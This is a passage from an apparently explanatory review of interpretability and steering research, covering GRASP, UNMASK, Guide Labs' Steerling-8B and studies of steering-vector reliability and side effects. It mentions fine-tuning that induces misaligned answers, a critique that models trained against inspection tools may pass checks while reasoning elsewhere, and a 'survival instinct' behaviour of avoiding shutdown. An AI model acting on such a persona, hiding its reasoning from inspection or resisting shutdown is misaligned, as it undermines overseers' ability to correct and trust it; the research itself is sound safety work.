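The researchers' repair method, GRASP, fine-tunes the model once to find the top singular vectors, u₁ and v₁, of each weight matrix's change, ΔW. It then discards the fine-tuned model and starts again from the original. During the second run, it subtracts from each update the part that lies along u₁v₁ᵀ. This prevents fine-tuning from increasing the model's reliance on the persona but preserves what the original model had already learned about it, whereas ablation would remove both.

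| Fine-tuning data | Unwanted behaviour | Ordinary | GRASP | Task score, ordinary | Task score, GRASP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure code | Misaligned answers | 4.0% | 0.0% | 93.9% | 92.3% |
| Bad medical advice | Misaligned answers | 2.7% | 0.5% | 2.28 out of 5 | 2.28 out of 5 |
| Right-leaning financial posts | Probability of a right-leaning answer | 0.473 | 0.397 | 0.77 out of 5 | 0.99 out of 5 |

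The result for insecure code is the most convincing. Misalignment disappeared while the model kept nearly all its skill at the task, so the removed directions cannot have encoded the task itself. They also worked better than directions found with labelled examples of misaligned answers, which left misalignment at 0.6% after one pass through the data and 3.3% after two. However, the test had only eight questions, each asked 100 times.

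In the medical test, misaligned answers fell from roughly 22 out of 800 to 4. Ablating the same kind of direction in the finished model reduced misalignment slightly further, but the model then refused to answer 65 of the 800 questions and did much worse at its task.

The financial data came from Reddit, and 70% of the posts leaned right. Before fine-tuning, the probability of a right-leaning answer on unrelated political topics was 0.336, so GRASP more than halved the drift. But the original model scored 1.69 for the substance of its financial advice, well above both fine-tuned versions. On both measures, the GRASP model fell between the original model and the ordinarily fine-tuned one, a result that weaker ordinary fine-tuning might also have produced.

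### Why a natural correlation escapes the theorem

Training changes a model most when the model predicts the data poorly. If the model already predicts that a persona will accompany a task, the persona's push is small. With a push of 0.4 instead of 4, the guarantee in the example becomes 1 − 2 / (0.4 × 5) = 0. An overlap can never be negative, so this guarantee doesn't constrain what the top singular vectors represent.

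Gilligan-Lee and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a correlation that the model had good reason to expect should not be removed. However, the calculation still returns top singular vectors, and GRASP would still block them even though they might belong to the task. The researchers recommend inspecting the vectors and using knowledge of the subject to decide, but none of their three experiments includes a natural correlation that would test this advice.

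Whether a pattern is spurious also doesn't depend on whether it is surprising. Pythia's pretraining text probably mentioned far more female nurses than male ones, so a method that looks for surprising patterns might miss the gender cue in the biographies. If a company fine-tunes a model to write in its house style, GRASP might remove that style because it is a consistent change that the original model would not have predicted.

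### From a pattern in the data to a causal test

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, published in August 2026, start from the training data and then test whether a model uses what they find. Their main task is to read two sentences and decide whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or does neither. They tested two older language models, BERT and RoBERTa, in four steps:

1. GPT-4o reads examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a one-line program that returns true or false.
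2. The researchers run the programs on 5,000 labelled examples and keep patterns that are linked to a label both in most of the sample and in a held-out part.
3. GPT-4o rewrites examples to remove a pattern without changing the correct answer. Another language model, Qwen3-32B, works out the answer again without seeing the label.
4. A model counts as using the pattern if its probability for the linked label falls by more than three percentage points on average and the fall is statistically significant.

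This process reduced 625 proposals to ten patterns. BERT used nine of them and RoBERTa six.

In one pattern, the first sentence contains "there", "was", "is" or "are" and the second contains "no" or "none". An invented example is "There are two dogs in the yard" followed by "There are no animals in the yard". Of the pairs with this pattern, 72% were contradictions, which gives odds of 0.72 / 0.28 = 2.6. The researchers report an odds ratio of 5.39, so the odds without the pattern were about 2.6 / 5.39 = 0.48, which corresponds to 32% contradictions.

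Changing the second sentence of the invented example to "The yard is empty of animals" would remove the pattern. On 78 real pairs, such changes lowered BERT's probability for "contradiction" by an average of 6.8 points, while RoBERTa's hardly moved (p = 0.91). Both models were tested on the same rewritten pairs. They were also trained on the same data, so both could have learned the correlation, but only BERT's answers depended on it.

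RoBERTa had passed an earlier screen because it wrongly answered "contradiction" unusually often when the pattern was present. So a link between a pattern and a model's mistakes doesn't show that the pattern causes them. But RoBERTa did use a broader pattern, any negation word in the second sentence, including "no" and "none". The null result shows only that these words made no difference in the 78 pairs, perhaps because the rest of the text made the contradiction obvious.

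Ravuru and Srivastava emphasise a different example, in which the first sentence contains a word such as "always" and the second a word such as "never". This pattern had the highest odds ratio of the ten, at 10.01, but failed the causal test on both models. The evidence is weaker here because only 27 pairs were usable and the average fall was 7.4 points, more than for the pattern that BERT did use. The researchers estimate that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of the size they observed.

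Whether a model adopts a cue also depends on what else predicts the answer. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026), another experiment with professional biographies, flipped a quarter of the training labels to make gender a comparably useful cue, because the words describing people's work predicted the answer so well.

### Cues that a model uses and should use

A causal test can also miss reliance. In film reviews, words such as "terrible" and "excellent" were strongly linked to the rating, but removing them changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average. None of the 13 patterns tested counted as used. Ravuru and Srivastava consider this result correct, since such words express the opinion that the classifier should detect.

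The result does not mean that BERT ignores these words, because a rewritten review has to stay negative and so still contains other signs of a bad opinion. When the researchers instead erased eight of the patterns from BERT's activations, accuracy on one set of reviews fell from 92.1% to 72.2%. The erasure may have removed information about more than the listed words, but BERT evidently needed some of what was removed.

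A positive result on the causal test shows that a model uses a pattern, but someone still has to decide whether the pattern is spurious. In a test on toxic online comments, both models used all ten patterns that the researchers found. Several were mentions of race, religion or sexual orientation, which should not make a comment toxic. But the pattern with the largest effect was insults such as "idiot" and "stupid", which are good evidence of toxicity.

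The patterns were still useful for repairing models. Ravuru and Srivastava used them to define groups for Kirichenko and colleagues' last-layer retraining, which normally requires people to label the groups. BERT's worst-group accuracy on the toxic comments rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with a published 70.1% for groups labelled by hand.

### What each method needs

The three methods need different things to detect a cue:

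| | SHIFT | GRASP | UNMASK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels | Task labels | None for the cue | Task labels |
| Human judgement | A person reviews every important feature | A person should check what the top vectors represent | None to find patterns, but some to decide which are spurious |
| Access to the model | Activations and gradients, plus trained sparse autoencoders | The weights before and after fine-tuning | Output probabilities |
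| Training data | The biased examples | None if the fine-tuned model already exists | A sample of examples |
| Likely to miss | Cues that the autoencoders do not capture | Cues that the base model already expected | Cues that no short program can describe |

UNMASK would probably work well on the biographies, since a one-line program can look for "she" and "her". The persona in the insecure code is harder to describe in a program, because the same flawed code can come from a saboteur or a teacher. GRASP needs no description of the persona, but it needs the base model's weights, which companies often keep secret. An outsider who can only query such a model and see its output probabilities could still run UNMASK's causal test, using examples from a similar dataset.

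## Steerling-8B, a language model with built-in concepts

Ravuru and Srivastava had to find patterns that a model might rely on before they could test any of them. The company Guide Labs tried to make that search unnecessary by building named concepts into a language model from the start of training. Guide Labs released the model, Steerling-8B, in February 2026 and published a technical report, *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, in June. Steerling-8B has about 8 billion parameters and extends the protein model's design to general text. As of August, it was the largest publicly available language model designed to be interpretable, according to *Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (2026).

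*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) described the plan for Steerling-8B before its release. Ismail and Adebayo co-founded Guide Labs. Ismail was the first author of the studies of image generators and proteins, and Adebayo was the first author of the tests with planted bugs.

Like the protein model, Steerling-8B learns by filling in masked text. It writes in blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and can fill in several tokens in a block at once, so a concept can influence a whole phrase rather than only the next word.

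### Labelling the training text

A concept layer needs labelled examples, and no suitable list of concepts existed for text in general. Guide Labs built one in three steps:

1. It sampled 6.6 million documents and split them into 44 million short chunks. A language model, Mistral-Small-3.1-24B, gave each chunk 10 to 15 tags on average.
2. It sorted the 14 million distinct tags into 80,000 clusters and had Mistral rate how coherent they were. It discarded about 17,000, had Mistral name the rest, and merged near-duplicates.
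3. It trained a smaller model to assign the resulting concepts to new text, then ran it on the whole corpus of about 11 billion chunks.

The final list has 33,732 concepts, such as "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations" and "Infant feeding nutrition". About 38% are scientific, and just over a hundred describe tone, demographic groups or topics relevant to safety.

The labels became less accurate at each step. Mistral also rated how well labels fitted their chunks, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). The average was 3.62 for the original tags, 3.50 for the concepts derived from them, and 2.94 for the smaller model's predictions, which are the labels Steerling-8B learned from. Guide Labs counted a score of 2, which means a surface mention, as a success. People who checked small samples from the first two steps gave scores about 0.4 points higher than Mistral's.

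Missing labels are harder to notice. When a chunk has no label for a concept, training treats the concept as absent. If the labelling model consistently missed sarcasm, Steerling-8B would learn to miss it too. Testing accuracy on new chunks labelled the same way would not reveal the fault, as with the swapped painters' names in the image generator.

Guide Labs also tested the names on people. For each concept, it listed the words that were unusually common in chunks with that label. Nine people tried to name 100 of these lists, and they rated the words as a recognisable concept in 55% of responses and as noise in 17%. Eight people then compared names for 34 of the lists without knowing where each name came from. For fit, Mistral's names scored 3.98 out of 5, human-written names scored 3.50, and names borrowed from similar concepts scored 2.72 or less. The names therefore fit the labelled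 text reasonably well. The study did not involve Steerling-8B, so it cannot show whether the model learned the concepts.

### Splitting a score into three parts

Before Steerling-8B chooses a token, it has a list of numbers, h, that summarises what it has computed for that position. The concept layer splits h into three parts:

h = known concepts + unknown concepts + residual

The known part adds up the embeddings of the named concepts, each multiplied by its activation. The unknown part does the same for 101,196 concepts that the model learns without labels, and the residual is whatever remains. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes some of the unknown concepts, including one for British spelling and one for broken Unicode characters.

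The output layer is linear, so each token's score is also a sum of contributions from the known concepts, the unknown concepts and the residual. As in the protein model, a concept contributes its activation times its outgoing weight for that token. If "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations" has an activation of 0.8 and an outgoing weight of 2.5 for the token "lease", it contributes 2.0 to the token's score. If the other known concepts contribute 0.5, the unknown ones 0.7 and the residual −0.2, the score is exactly 3.0.

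This exactness doesn't show that the concept names are accurate. Swapping the names "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations" and "Infant feeding nutrition" after training would leave every number unchanged. The sum would remain exact even if random vectors replaced all the concept embeddings, because the residual is defined as the difference. Guide Labs acknowledges that if the residual dominated, the split would be "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". It also gives an example of concept leakage, in which a "sports" concept also encodes gender. The arithmetic would correctly predict the effect of changing that concept, but the name would describe only part of what the concept encodes.

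The 2025 design had no residual. Guide Labs tried removing the residual from a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, and accuracy on HellaSwag, a test of choosing sensible endings for short texts, was about 31% instead of 36%. Guide Labs therefore kept the residual but randomly switched it off during part of training to discourage the model from relying on it.

Another experiment at that size shows how a concept's name can fail to describe what the concept does. During training, Guide Labs sometimes replaced the model's concept activations with the true labels, a partial version of independent training. Phasing this out completely early in training left the model's language ability unchanged, but the words that each concept promoted matched its name much less well, scoring about 2.6 out of 5 instead of 3.7. Both models' output scores could still be split exactly into contributions.

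### Four measures of interpretability

Steerling-8B can fail to learn a named concept, either because the model does not detect it or because the output does not use it. Guide Labs tracks four measures related to these failures. The table compares Steerling-8B's results with values the company extrapolated from smaller models.

| Measure | What it compares | Extrapolated | Steerling-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
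| Concept loss (lower is better) | Predicted concepts and labels | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | Overlap between the known and unknown parts | 2.19 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | Size of both concept parts and the residual | 0.919 | 0.876 |
| Known concept alignment, 1 to 5 (higher is better) | A concept's name and the tokens it promotes most | 3.87 | 3.77 |

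A high concept loss for one concept would show that the model does not detect it. Labels apply to whole chunks, so training first combines the activations a₁, a₂, … of a chunk's tokens:

probability that the concept is in the chunk = 1 − (1 − a₁) × (1 − a₂) × …

One strong activation anywhere is enough to match a concept label, so the model could activate "Tenant-landlord Legal Relations" only on a comma. This makes it less certain that a concept's contribution to a particular word is meaningful.

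The average loss of 0.002 is weak evidence that the model detects concepts well, because almost all the concepts are absent from any given chunk. In a test of the labelling model, chunks received about eight labels each. A model that ignored the text and gave every concept the same probability, 8 in 33,732, would have an average loss of about 0.0022. Guide Labs' *Steerling-8B* (2026), the release announcement, reports better evidence, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts in new text.

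Known concept alignment is the closest equivalent to reading the protein model's weights. Guide Labs finds the tokens with the highest outgoing weights for a concept and uses Mistral to score how well they match its name. A concept like the spoiled aromaticity should score badly, since its weights would be near zero and its top tokens would be arbitrary. But the published figure of about 3.8 is an average over a random sample of concepts, so it doesn't show how many concepts score badly. The average would be the same if a fifth of all concepts scored 1 and the rest averaged 4.5, in which case more than 6,700 concepts would have names unrelated to their effects.

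Concept contribution would reveal a model that relies on the residual, but not one that ignores its named concepts, because the measure counts known and unknown concepts together:

contribution = (|known| + |unknown|) / (|known| + |unknown| + |residual|)

A model that used only unknown concepts could score 1. The absolute values can also hide cancellation. If the known part adds 5 to a score, the unknown part subtracts 5 and the residual adds 1, the formula gives 10/11, or 91%, even though the known and unknown parts cancel and the total equals the residual. Guide Labs also removed the residual from the finished model and reports only a small effect on several benchmarks. That suggests the residual matters little, but the model could still rely mostly on unknown concepts.

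### Does scale help?

Guide Labs claims that interpretability improves with scale. In its smaller models, all four measures improved as training compute increased. The fitted curves explained 50% to 73% of the variation between models, and the company extrapolated them about 250-fold to predict Steerling-8B's results. Two results were slightly worse than predicted and one was better.

Steerling-8B's own pretraining was less steady. Concept contribution rose from 0.62 to 0.85, but alignment peaked near 4 in the first third and then declined. Independence loss stayed low for most of the run and rose sharply in the final third. Guide Labs blames the rise on its training schedules, including one that eventually masked about 80% of the text. Mid-training, a further 150 billion tokens with different settings, reduced the overlap by 19%. More compute therefore helped only with suitable settings,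 and the problem had not appeared in the small models.

Guide Labs trained pairs of smaller models with and without the concept layer. The models with the layer had slightly higher prediction error, and the gap did not grow with compute. The layer's share of the parameters also shrinks as models get larger, to about 4% in Steerling-8B.

| Model | Training compute relative to Steerling-8B | Average of seven benchmarks |
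|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | about 2× | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | about 2× | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | about 2× | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | about 4× | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | about 5× | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | about 16× | 60.0 |

The six other models average 57.8, so Steerling-8B is about 11% below them, close to the company's figure of roughly 10%. It leads LLaMA2 and DeepSeek only because of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and without GSM8K its average is slightly lower than theirs. Steerling-8B scored 44.4% on GSM8K, compared with 13.1% for LLaMA2 and 17.4% for DeepSeek. Mid-training on a mixture with extra mathematics had raised its score from 14.0%. None of these comparisons isolates the concept layer's effect on performance, because the models also differ in their data and design.

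### From a harmful answer to a refusal

Guide Labs' *Alignment Without Retraining* (2026) proposes a two-stage procedure that uses the concepts to audit the model for harmful behaviour and then correct it. In the paper's example, someone asks which household materials can make an explosive device, and the model answers with a list.

1. **Rank the concepts.** For each chunk of the answer, add up every concept's contributions to the chosen tokens. In a harmless example from the technical report, about putting all one's savings into one stock, "Risk and Danger" contributed more than "Investing and Capital Markets".
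2. **Find similar training text.** Search the 11 billion training chunks for those that most resemble the answer.
3. **Suppress the responsible concepts.** Push the model's internal numbers away from each concept, and also lower the scores of the tokens that the concept promotes.
4. **Or copy a refusal.** Record the concept activations that go with "I cannot help with that", and impose them on the harmful prompt.

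Guide Labs used the fourth step in the explosives example, and the model replied, "I can not help with that."

The second step finds documents by resemblance, which doesn't show that they influenced the output. In its post, the company describes the retrieved documents as having shaped the output, but in its later technical report it explicitly makes no claim about influence. One match in the post pairs a proof that the square root of 2 is irrational with a blurb for an article called "Changing culture through language".

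Suppression takes some care because subtracting a concept can promote unrelated words. If a concept has an outgoing weight of −2 for "problem", subtracting the concept raises the score of "problem". Guide Labs saw this with a concept for publishing, where plain subtraction promoted "problem" and "breakpoints". It therefore changes only the tokens with positive weights:

new score = old score − strength × max(0, outgoing weight)

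On harmful prompts from a public dataset called WildGuard, suppression combined with copied refusals reduced the share of harmful answers from 80% to 29%. Guide Labs reports that this was better than fine-tuning a LLaMA-8B model on 10,000 corrective examples, although the two methods started from different models. The test covered only harmful prompts, so it does not show how often the method would block harmless ones. It also does not show whether the concept names are correct, because copying a refusal imposes a whole pattern of activations, which could work even if every name were wrong.

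### Steering toward named concepts

Steering toward a single concept is a better test of whether its name is accurate. Steerling-8B already has an embedding for each concept, so steering doesn't require estimating a direction from examples. Guide Labs steers the model by adding the embedding to its activations at the masked positions, over several layers.

*Steering Interpretable Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) tested 100 concepts with 20 prompts each. Mistral scored each text on whether it expressed the concept and on its quality. Steering raised the average concept score from 0.015 to 0.783 and lowered the average quality score by 16%, from 1.633 to 1.371. If the scale ran from 0 to 2, as in the company's later test, a concept score of 0.783 could mean that 39% of the texts clearly expressed the concept and the rest did not express it at all, or that most expressed it weakly.

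The technical report covers 72 randomly chosen concepts and compares steering with simply putting the concept's name and description in the prompt.

| Method | Concept, 0 to 2 | Quality, 0 to 2 | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.033 | 1.108 | 0.065 |
| Concept in the prompt | 0.908 | 1.588 | 1.156 |
| Steering | 1.072 | 0.972 | 1.020 |
| Steering after mid-training | 1.247 | 1.064 | 1.148 |

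The first three rows describe the model before mid-training. Steering expressed the concepts more strongly than prompting did, but the text was much worse. The harmonic mean of the two scores, which is low if either score is low, was higher for prompting. After mid-training, steering only matched that earlier harmonic mean for prompting.

The harmonic mean can still make steering look better than it is, because Guide Labs averages each score across texts before combining the two. If half the texts scored 2 for the concept and 0 for quality, and the other half scored the reverse, both averages and their harmonic mean would be 1, even though every text had failed. When the company instead combined the two scores for each text before averaging, the result after mid-training was 0.963.

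The company also found that, before mid-training, steering worked poorly for less frequent concepts, and roughly a third of concepts never activated at any strength. Those concepts may not be unlearned, since the model might still detect them in ordinary text, but users could not have relied on their names to control the model.

Guide Labs attributed the failures to the model not having been trained on this kind of intervention. So during mid-training, it added concept embeddings to the model's internal numbers and rewarded the model for activating the concept and producing words typical of it. The company reports that concepts then activated in a single step, but it does not give a new count of failures. Much of the improvement may have had other causes. In a shorter trial, mid-training without these exercises raised the concept score from 1.072 to 1.208, and adding them raised it only to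 1.244. The exercises improved quality more, from 0.989 to 1.139.

### Do the named concepts do anything?

A LessWrong post with the same title as the release, *Steerling-8B*, objects that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable without the concepts affecting its decisions. The post calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", which means training a model on the output of the tool used to inspect it. The model may then learn to pass the tool's checks while its real reasoning happens elsewhere.

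Any active concept with unequal outgoing weights changes the token probabilities at the output layer, so the objection, taken literally, fails there. A more plausible version is that the named concepts activate because training rewards their activation, while the unknown concepts determine most of the answer. The published concept contribution cannot rule this out.

The steering results are evidence that the concept names are not arbitrary. Adding a randomly chosen concept's embedding made the text express the named concept far more often than chance. But this shows only that adding a concept from outside can influence the text, not that the concept was responsible for anything the model wrote on its own. The results after mid-training are even weaker evidence, because Guide Labs had by then trained the model to respond to such additions.

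Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) ran a rare outside test of Steerling-8B in *Interpretability without actionability*. They gave the model 400 patient descriptions, 144 of which involved a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction, and searched its answers for words signalling urgency. They then chose the 20 concepts most associated with detecting each type of hazard and set their activations to values between 0 and 1.

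Setting the concepts to 0 gave the best result, which is odd, since removing concepts that help detect hazards should make detection worse. The table covers 132 hazards written by a physician. The model originally detected 47 of them and missed 85.

| Concepts set to 0 | Missed hazards corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| 20 associated with the hazard | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
| Random | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |

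The difference between the two rows was not statistically significant (p = 0.84). Basu and colleagues conclude that steering the relevant concepts was no better than random disturbance. Using activation values typical of successful detections did not help either.

The experiment is weaker evidence about the concept names than this suggests, because the model could barely do the task. Across all 400 cases, it raised an alarm for 35% of the hazards and 30% of the harmless cases. The researchers also appear to have let it choose words partly at random, so a second run could give a different answer without any intervention. The model flagged 36% of the 132 hazards here. If it had flagged them at random at that rate, a second run would catch about 30 of the hazards it had missed and miss about 30 of those it had caught. The results for random concepts are close to that.

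A fairer test would remove the randomness and use a task the model can do. Steerling-8B was also a base model, not trained to follow instructions. The August version of *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* adds such training, so researchers could repeat the experiment on a more suitable model.

As with the protein model, a more direct test would be to shuffle some concepts' labels before training, then check whether alignment scores fall and steering fails for those concepts. This would take a lot of compute at full size, since pretraining used 320 graphics processors for about 21 days. The 1.5-billion-parameter models that the company used to choose its settings would be large enough for a first attempt.

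## Which behaviours steering vectors can change

Steerling-8B has a built-in embedding for each named concept, but most language models have no named concepts to steer. People usually steer these models with steering vectors, which are controls made from examples. Some work well, while others do nothing or have the opposite of the intended effect. Several research groups have tried to predict which ones will fail.

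### Making a steering vector from examples

A steering vector is a list of numbers that someone adds to a model's activations while it writes. The usual recipe needs pairs of texts that differ in one behaviour. To make a vector for impatience, for example, researchers ask the model whether it would prefer 10 dollars now or 100 dollars in a week. They run the model once with the impatient answer filled in and once with the patient one, and record one layer's activations each time. After a few hundred pairs, they calculate

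steering vector = average activations with the behaviour − average activations without it

During generation, they add a multiple of this vector to the activations of the same layer:

new activations = old activations + strength × steering vector

Suppose a layer has only two activations, which average (3, 1) for impatient answers and (1, 1) for patient ones. The steering vector is the difference, (2, 0). Adding it at a strength of 1 moves the patient average onto the impatient one, and a negative strength pushes the model toward patient answers.

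The calculation produces a steering vector even if the model has no consistent representation of the behaviour. In the protein model, a near-zero weight showed that a control did nothing, but a steering vector has no such weight to check.

### Inputs that move the wrong way

*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan, Chanin and colleagues, 2024) tested vectors for 40 behaviours in two chat models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-1.5-14B. Each question had two possible answers, one of which matched the behaviour. The researchers subtracted the other answer's score from the matching answer's, and measured how much this difference rose as they increased the steering strength.

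The effect of steering varied widely, both between behaviours and between questions about the same behaviour. For several behaviours, steering shifted the answers to almost half the questions in the wrong direction, which a vector with no real effect would also do by chance. For some behaviours, though, the questions formed two distinct clusters, one of which shifted in the wrong direction, so those vectors had a systematic effect.

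How well steering worked depended partly on a spurious cue, the answer's label. Steering often worked much better when the answer matching the behaviour had a particular label, such as "B" rather than "A", and the favoured label differed between behaviours. The researchers had already balanced the labels in the training pairs, but this did not solve the problem.

Behaviours that were easy to steer in one model were usually easy to steer in the other (rank correlation 0.77). Tan and colleagues concluded that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. The vectors often still worked when the prompt's instructions changed. They tended to transfer less well if the new instructions also changed how the model behaved without steering, although this link was weak. That would be a drawback for steering a model toward something it doesn't normally do.

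### Two measurements that predict success

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for an explanation in the model's activations. They made vectors for 36 behaviours in Llama-2-7B, using 250 training pairs for each, and tested each vector on 500 new questions. Steering pushed the model the wrong way on about a third of the questions, and this rate ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviours. Two measurements of the training pairs helped predict which behaviours steering would work well on.

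Directional agreement measures how closely the pairs' activation differences point the same way. For each pair, the researchers subtract one set of activations from the other, then take the cosine similarity between this difference and the steering vector. If three pairs have the differences (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1), the steering vector is their average, (2, 0), and the average similarity is 0.93. Differences of (2, 0), (2, 4) and (2, −4) give the same steering vector, but the average similarity is only 0.63.

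The discriminability index, d′, measures how well the vector's direction separates the two kinds of answer. The researchers project every activation onto the line through the two averages and calculate

d′ = distance between the two averages / typical spread within each group

If the averages are 2 units apart and each group has a standard deviation of 0.25, d′ is 8 and the groups hardly overlap. With a standard deviation of 1, d′ is 2, and about 16% of each group lies on the wrong side of the midpoint between the averages if the values follow a bell curve.

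Behaviours with higher agreement and a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer questions where steering had the opposite of the intended effect. Both measurements use activations that the researchers had already recorded to make the vector, so they take almost no extra computation. Braun and colleagues tested only one model, and only on multiple-choice questions, and they did not propose a cut-off for rejecting a vector.

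Agreement can also be misleadingly high. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) compared seven ways of writing the training prompts. When an instruction to show or avoid the behaviour came before each question, the differences agreed so closely that ten pairs were enough for a stable vector for most behaviours. Yet no type of prompt steered clearly better than the others. The repeated instruction probably adds a similar difference to every pair, whether or not that difference controls the behaviour. Behaviours can therefore be fairly compared by agreement only if their prompts have the same format.

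Braun also trained linear classifiers to distinguish the two kinds of answer. They separated the activations almost completely, even for behaviours that were hard to steer. This is only weak evidence that a better direction exists, because he tested the classifiers on the same 1,000 activations he had used to train them. Each activation has 4,096 numbers, and when each example has more numbers than there are examples, a linear classifier can nearly always separate two groups, even with random labels.

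### Newer models and free text

*Sweep Less, Steer More* (Hundia, Goyal and colleagues, November 2026) tested d′ on five behaviours in three newer models: Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. The multiple-choice results support the earlier finding. With the best settings, steering raised the share of matching answers by an average of 48 percentage points for the three behaviours with a d′ of roughly 5 to 10, and by 20 points for the two with a d′ of about 2.

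The main use of d′ was to choose which layer to steer. An exhaustive search over 22 layers and five strengths takes 110 test runs. Testing only the layer with the highest d′ takes five runs, and testing the top three takes 15. The table shows the median share of the exhaustive search's improvement that the shorter searches achieved.

| Test, and where the training activations came from | Top layer | Best of top three |
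|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, answer letter | 83% | 97% |
| Free text, average over the response | 89% | 100% |
| Free text, just before the response | 80% | 99% |
| Free text, last token of the response | 33% | 90% |

These figures are high, but Hundia and colleagues compared d′ only with the full search. Always steering at the same middle layer might have worked nearly as well, since Tan and colleagues had found that the best layer was similar for many behaviours.

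The free-text results also suggest that some behaviours may seem hard to steer because of how the vector was built. Survival instinct, a model's tendency to avoid being shut down, had a low d′ in the multiple-choice test. In free text, vectors made from activations just before the response raised its score to at least 0.99 out of 1 in all three models, while vectors made from activations averaged over the response reached only 0.45 to 0.87. After a poor result, it may therefore be worth building the vector differently before giving up on the behaviour.

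The researchers also tried to use the same line to judge single answers by checking which side of the midpoint each steered answer fell on. This worked almost perfectly on multiple-choice questions for the three behaviours with a high d′, but hardly better than chance for the other two. The results for free text were inconsistent.

A model's sensitivity to small disturbances may also predict whether steering succeeds. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), a 2026 study by Billa found that more sensitive layers were harder to steer, with an overall correlation of −0.71 across 26 layers.

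Whether steering works also depends on its strength. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) generated 1.4 million steered texts with three small models, covering 150 concepts. Weak steering left the concept out, while strong steering produced text that no longer answered the prompt. Between 11% and 23% of attempts succeeded, depending on the model and the type of vector. These rates include many strengths that no careful user would choose, so they understate how well a vector can work at a well-chosen strength. Surface features such as emojis and capital letters, though easy to describe, were harder to produce than warnings or personas.

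### What else a vector changes

A steering vector can succeed at its task and still control a model poorly because it also changes other things. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) studied this with artificial sentences labelled for four concepts: voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. They made positive sentiment and science increasingly correlated in the data they used to train probes and sparse autoencoders. They did not change the language models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B.

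The concepts remained fairly easy to detect. The probes recovered them about equally well at all correlations up to 0.5, and outperformed the sparse autoencoders at correlations up to 0.9. Most autoencoder features responded to only one concept, but each concept was spread over about ten features.

Steering with those features was less precise. The researchers steered the feature that best matched each concept and calculated

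selectivity = effect on the intended concept / total effect on unrelated concepts

The average was between 0.25 and 0.84, depending on the model, the autoencoder and the correlation. At 0.5, the side effects add up to twice the intended effect. For a sentiment feature, that total covers eight unrelated values, such as "past tense" and "news", so the average side effect would be a quarter of the intended one. Mueller and colleagues set each feature to five times its normal maximum and measured the effects with probes rather than in generated text, so ordinary steering might be more selective.

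The pattern of side effects stayed much the same when the correlation was raised from 0.1 to 0.9, so cleaner training data for the autoencoder probably would not have prevented them. Steering two features at once produced almost exactly the sum of their separate effects. At least in this simple setting, a user can therefore predict the side effects of steering a pair of features by measuring each feature's side effects and adding them.

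In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) made steering vectors for 67 behaviours in three models and measured their side effects in generated text. Another language model scored every text for all 67 behaviours on a scale from 1 to 4. In each model, 47 to 52 of the vectors reliably changed the behaviour they were made for. Each of these also changed about 22 to 33 other behaviours, typically by 0.20 to 0.25 points. Many of the side effects followed one pattern, in which the model became either more elaborate or more terse.

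People often check for side effects by comparing the directions of two steering vectors. Even the best of several similarity measures explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. Similarity is symmetric, so it can't capture side effects that depend on which vector is applied. In Gemma-3-4B, steering toward thoroughness made the model disclose more uncertainty, while steering toward disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

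Ong and colleagues instead estimated how a push at one layer changes the activations four or five layers later, where they trained a probe for each behaviour:

predicted side effect = (estimated change in the later layer) · (probe for the other behaviour)

They learned both parts from about 1,300 to 2,000 unsteered texts per model, whereas measuring all the side effects took about 128,000 steered texts. Among the tenth of side effects that the method predicted to be largest, it correctly predicted whether a behaviour would increase or decrease 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The method was less useful for predicting the size of a side effect, which depended mostly on how easily the other behaviour changed in general. A language model produced the scores, and blind human ratings reproduced its ordering for four of fifteen main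 behaviours.

### Screening vectors before use

Knowing that a vector will fail is useful even if nobody can repair it, because the user can try a prompt or retrain the model instead of relying on a safety control that does nothing. If the vector works but has known side effects, the user can watch for them. For instance, someone who steers a model to be concise could check whether it still explains its warnings.

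Even an imperfect check can help. In an invented example, a company has 100 steering vectors, 20 of which do not work. The check rejects 15 of those 20 and 5 good ones, so 5 of the remaining 80 do not work.

| | Work | Do not work | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 100 vectors | 80 | 20 | 20% |
| 80 accepted vectors | 75 | 5 | 6.25% |
| 20 rejected vectors | 5 | 15 | 75% |

The failure rate among the vectors in use falls from 20% to about 6%, but five working vectors are lost. The 20% starting rate is realistic, since 22% to 30% of the vectors that Ong and colleagues made did not reliably change their target behaviour.

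A report on a real check would need to give two error rates: the share of broken vectors the check accepts (5 of 20, or 25%, in this example) and the share of working vectors it rejects (5 of 80, or 6.25%). Overall accuracy is not enough, because accepting every vector would be right 80% of the time, compared with 90% for this check.

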